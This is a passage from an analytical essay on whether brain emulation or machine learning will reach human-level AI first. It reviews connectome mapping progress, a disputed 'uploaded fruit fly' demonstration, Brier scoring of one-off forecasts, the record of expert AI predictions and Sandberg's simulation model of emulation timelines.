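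Better wording would not remove all the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AI will arrive. Some of the spread in the emulation figures probably reflects this kind of disagreement, but the surveys can't show how much.

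## How far these surveys can be trusted as forecasts

None of the forecasts about which route will come first has been settled yet. Metaculus has not resolved its question, and AI researchers disagree about whether any existing system has reached human level. But nearly sixteen years have passed since the Oxford poll, long enough to see how much progress each route has made and to compare experts' other predictions with what happened.

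### The two routes in December 2026

Machine-learning systems can now work on their own for long stretches and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They are less reliable at open-ended research. Whether they count as human-level AI depends on the definition, which differs between surveys.

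Nobody has convincingly emulated even a worm. *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models that reproduce a few of its behaviours in a simulated body, but too little is known about what the neurons do to emulate it convincingly. According to Schons, the best recordings capture the activity of about half the neurons at once in a worm held still, and less than a third when it can crawl.

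The fruit fly has the largest brain that anyone has mapped completely. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, that took a decade to make. The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, is based on an earlier map of a female brain. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how simplified that model is. It gives every neuron the same electrical properties and calculates the strength of each connection by multiplying the number of synapses by a single constant for the whole brain. It still predicts which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar. Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu now works, advertises a 91% match with the real fly's neural responses. The model does not fly, court or learn, so this figure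 does not measure how well it reproduces the rest of a fly's behaviour.

The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, published a summary in May 2026 that also covers progress in larger brains. The table combines its figures with those of Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons, and Januszewski and Jain.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten animals | A few behaviours in a simulated body |
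| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole nervous system, in both sexes | Whole brain with identical, simplified neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | Under a million | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | Mostly single circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Whole brain with guessed wiring |

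In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to run the human model in the last row. It had the right number of neurons, but the researchers estimated its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. They simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of normal speed. By the roadmap's definitions, the model is a simulation, not an emulation.

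The Allen Institute expects emulations of a fly and a zebrafish within three to eight years and of a human in a few decades. Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects it to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, which would not meet the 2024 neuroscience survey's definition.

These dates are hard to reconcile with that survey. Its median respondent gave only a 10% chance of an emulated worm by 2035, while the Allen Institute expects an emulated fly by 2034. The survey defined emulation more strictly. The optimistic dates also come from people who work on emulation and want others to join or fund them, though these people know the recent techniques better than most neuroscientists do.

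### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026 Eon's chief executive announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating beside a display of flickering neurons, and millions of people saw the announcement.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that, in the demonstration, contact with virtual sugar or dust activated sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model, which then ran for 15 milliseconds. The software read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and turned it into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom". A separate model of the fly's body carried out the command using existing controllers for walking and grooming. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into movement, and the demonstration included none of them. The essay argues that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed;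 otherwise walk) could replace the whole brain model and produce much the same video.

Another group soon showed that lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain has been copied accurately. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) reports that a University of Washington team connected a worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The resulting fly walked very realistically. Shiu agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that Eon's fly was not a full copy and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Carboncopies, which promotes emulation, responded to the episode by calling for agreed definitions and tests.

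Somebody must eventually judge whether a forecast came true, but Metaculus's rules include no test for whether a brain has been emulated. A convincing video of a virtual person could therefore start the same argument that fly demonstrations have, with far more at stake. When the map of the male fly's nervous system came out in September, hobbyists soon had "fly brains" playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration's creator admitted that the fly had been overtrained on a single song.

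### Scoring a forecast of one event

The Brier score is a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − x)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. The table scores three imaginary people who gave different probabilities that emulation would come first.

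| Probability given to emulation | Score if machine learning comes first | Score if emulation comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 15% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

If machine learning comes first, the person who said 1% gets by far the best score. But suppose the true chance was 15%, meaning that emulation would come first in 15 of every 100 histories that looked the same when the three people answered. Their average scores over all those histories would be 0.138, 0.128 and 0.147, where lower is better. The person who said 15% is therefore the best forecaster and the person who said 1% is the worst, even though the person who said 1% gets the best score in 85 of every 100 histories.

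A single result is also weak evidence about whom to believe next time. If emulation does not come first, someone who said 1% will have given that outcome a 99% chance, and someone who said 25% will have given it 75%, so the result favours the first person by 0.99/0.75, or 1.32 to 1. A reader who began with no preference between them should end up only 57% confident in the one who said 1%. Pushing the odds past 20 to 1 would take 11 independent events of this kind, all with the same result, or 20 events if the second person had said 15%, but there will be only one first human-level AI.

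The surveys are hard to score as forecasts because only Metaculus's 1.3% is a probability that brain emulation will be the first human-level AI. Even if every survey gave such a probability, a fair comparison would need forecasts made at the same time.

### Who would still call it open

Hanson would probably not concede, because he thinks impressive systems don't settle the question while people still do most of the world's work. Today's AI also falls far short of the shares of income and computing power that would settle his bets.

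Others think trained systems lack something essential and will stop improving before they reach human level. But even on Schons's optimistic date for emulation, machine learning would have to stay below human level for about another twenty years for emulation to have a chance of getting there first. Schons doubts that AI can shorten the wait by much, because scanning a brain means handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done.

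Some enthusiasts would argue that emulation needs less detail than neuroscientists suppose. In a comment on the essay about Eon's fly, one reader noted that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers, and argued that large brains should tolerate similar errors. On this view, each neuron in a worm has its own job, but many neurons in a brain of 100,000 are interchangeable, so rough neuron models with accurate wiring might be good enough. Another reader objected that random errors may cancel out but systematic ones do not. A tiny dose of LSD, for example, disturbs the same kind of signal everywhere and changes the mind a great deal. If the first reader is right, the failure to emulate a worm is weaker evidence about larger brains than it seems, and emulation could come sooner than the surveyed neuroscientists expect, though it would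 still require the human wiring diagram.

### The record of expert forecasts about AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The experts' dates contradicted each other, and as a group they looked just like non-experts' dates and like old predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The data did not support the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

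The study mainly showed that the experts couldn't all be right. Most of the 95 dates were still in the future, so some could still prove correct. Anyone who repeated the usual "15 to 25 years" in 2012 was predicting 2027 to 2037, which now looks reasonable, although people had already been saying "15 to 25 years" for decades.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project came from the field's leading researchers and would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, but it was wildly wrong. Dreyfus, who criticized the field's early optimism from outside, was very perceptive, and he later refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. A survey can miss the best forecasters because they don't count as experts or won't take part.

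Armstrong and colleagues classed brain emulation as a "plan", a claim that if somebody scans a brain and simulates the scan, the result will be an AI. Even a sound plan doesn't establish when anyone will carry it out. They were more critical of a forecast by Hanson, who used the timing of past upheavals such as farming and industry to predict another one, possibly caused by emulations. They asked whether the pattern would have survived small changes in history. If Europe had lacked large coal deposits, for instance, industry might have come much later, and the same method would have given a different date. They thought Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, was much more robust to such changes.

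They concluded that explicit models beat unaided judgement and that experts are generally overconfident. But they also thought that judgement formed over years of related work may be the best tool available in a field this difficult. Practice can't improve predicted dates for AI much, because someone who predicts human-level AI in 2050 may never find out whether they were right, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day.

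More recent forecasts have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about distant catastrophes and nearer events. Four of the AI questions have since resolved, three about scores on standard tests and one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance that progress would be at least this fast, and the experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Answering 50% to all four questions would have been more accurate than either group's forecasts. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but four related questions are too few to rank the two groups with much confidence.

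AI researchers' predicted dates have also changed a lot. AI Impacts has asked the same question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in each of its surveys.

| Survey | Date for a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. If the researchers had learned only that HLMI had not yet arrived, they should have moved their date later, from 2061 to 2069 on the halving curve used earlier. They instead moved it to 2042, so developments in AI must have surprised them, unless the change came from different people answering. The 2016 respondents were presumably as sincere as those in 2024, and the forecast could change again.

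If experts still predict dates for AI that are too late, then estimates that combine their dates with the neuroscientists' overstate the chance that emulation will come first. Nobody can check yet whether the neuroscientists' dates for emulation are also too late, because the earliest of their median dates is 2035, for a 10% chance of an emulated worm.

### A model in place of a poll

Surveys collect conclusions without showing how people reached them. Sandberg's 2014 simulation, with its median date of 2064, makes every assumption visible. It requires a large enough computer that the project can afford, a working scanner and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan. The date of the first emulation is the latest of three dates:

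T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

To get one scenario, the program draws each uncertain quantity at random.

- The necessary level of detail comes from a bell curve centred on a detailed electrical model of each cell.
- The budget for the computer is between a million and a billion dollars, with each tenfold range equally likely.
- The future price of computing follows an S-shaped curve that the program fits to a random resample of historical data.
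- Serious work on scanning begins at some point in the 30 years after 2014. It succeeds about ten years later on average, with a standard deviation of ten years.
- Interpreting the scans begins at the same time, but with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Repeating this 100,000 times produced a range of dates. Among the scenarios where emulation arrives, a quarter have it by 2053 and three quarters by 2080. Hardware was the last obstacle in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

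The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the computing curve. When Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curve with a plain exponential, the median moved from 2064 to 2115. The exponential never levels off, but it follows the slower long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Hanson criticized an earlier version of the model in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, calling it "crazy implausible" that computing costs would soon stop falling for good while artificial brains still cost more to run than natural ones. He also objected that the model's budget never grows, as if the economy had stopped growing.

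The choice of curve for computer prices also changes the chance that emulation comes first. When Sandberg's main result is combined with the 2023 survey's dates for HLMI, as the neuroscientists' dates were, that chance is roughly 25%. This figure includes the 20% of scenarios in which emulation never succeeds, and assumes that the slowest quarter of the successes fall between 2080 and 2120. The exponential version gives about 8%, close to the 9% from the neuroscientists, so changing the curve makes about as much difference as replacing the model with their survey.

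The model, too, relies on expert opinion. Its central level of detail comes from the consensus of the 2007 Oxford workshop, and Sandberg describes many of the other inputs as his own guesses. He also ignores electricity, although some scenarios need more than the whole world was generating at the time.

When a forecast states its assumptions, other people can check them. Sandberg's model left out data storage because he expected it to be adequate many years before processing power was. Zanichelli and colleagues now find that the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are memory capacity and the speed at which chips exchange data, not raw processing, though they consider the shortage of biological data a more fundamental problem. Anyone can add a memory requirement to Sandberg's model and run it again, but no one can adjust the 2011 votes this way because the survey didn't ask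 respondents about memory.

### If emulation comes second

Even if another kind of human-level AI made all the analysis and programming almost instant, emulation would still have to wait for laboratory work. Growing neurons to measure how they change over time takes one to three months for each batch. Tests on at least one mouse would take another two to four months, and a human brain would take two to four months more. The whole process could take six months if nothing goes wrong, but more than a year is more likely.

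One detailed emulation running at normal speed might need about 20,000 of the processors that AI companies use. At $2 an hour each, an hour of its thought would cost $40,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior professional. Cheaper methods may turn up, but AI would be getting cheaper at the same time. On these figures, emulations would have little effect on the economy or on how the arrival of AI goes, unless governments halted other AI long enough for emulations to catch up.

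Some of the disagreement between surveys matters less than it seems, because emulation could be achieved first and still be displaced by a cheaper alternative within a few years. Hanson's forecast of an economy run by emulated workers depends at least as much on price as on which technology comes first, and none of the six exercises asked about price.

### What the surveys are still good for

The surveys share most of the known weaknesses of expert judgement about AI and have several of their own. Few of them asked for a probability, and the best-known percentages come from small groups with a special interest in the subject. Publishing these percentages can do harm if readers mistake them for measurements. For example, a funder who believed in 2011 that emulation had a 25% chance of coming first might have spent money on the wrong neuroscience, or on preparing for emulated workers who were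 never likely to arrive in time.

The surveys are more useful as a record of what people believed and why than as forecasts. The 2012–2013 survey, for example, shows that not every expert of the time expected neural networks to reach human-level AI first. The surveys also show that respondents disagreed about how much work would remain after someone emulated a mouse brain. Funders can act on this disagreement because experiments on small animals bear directly on it.

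Surveys also record predictions in advance, so people can't quietly revise them later. If researchers emulate a fly by 2034, the specialists at the Allen Institute will have earned more trust about the human brain than the neuroscientists who doubted that even a worm would be emulated by then. If researchers miss that date, the neuroscientists' forecast of 2125 for a human brain will look more sensible, although other kinds of AI may by then have made it matter much less when that happens.
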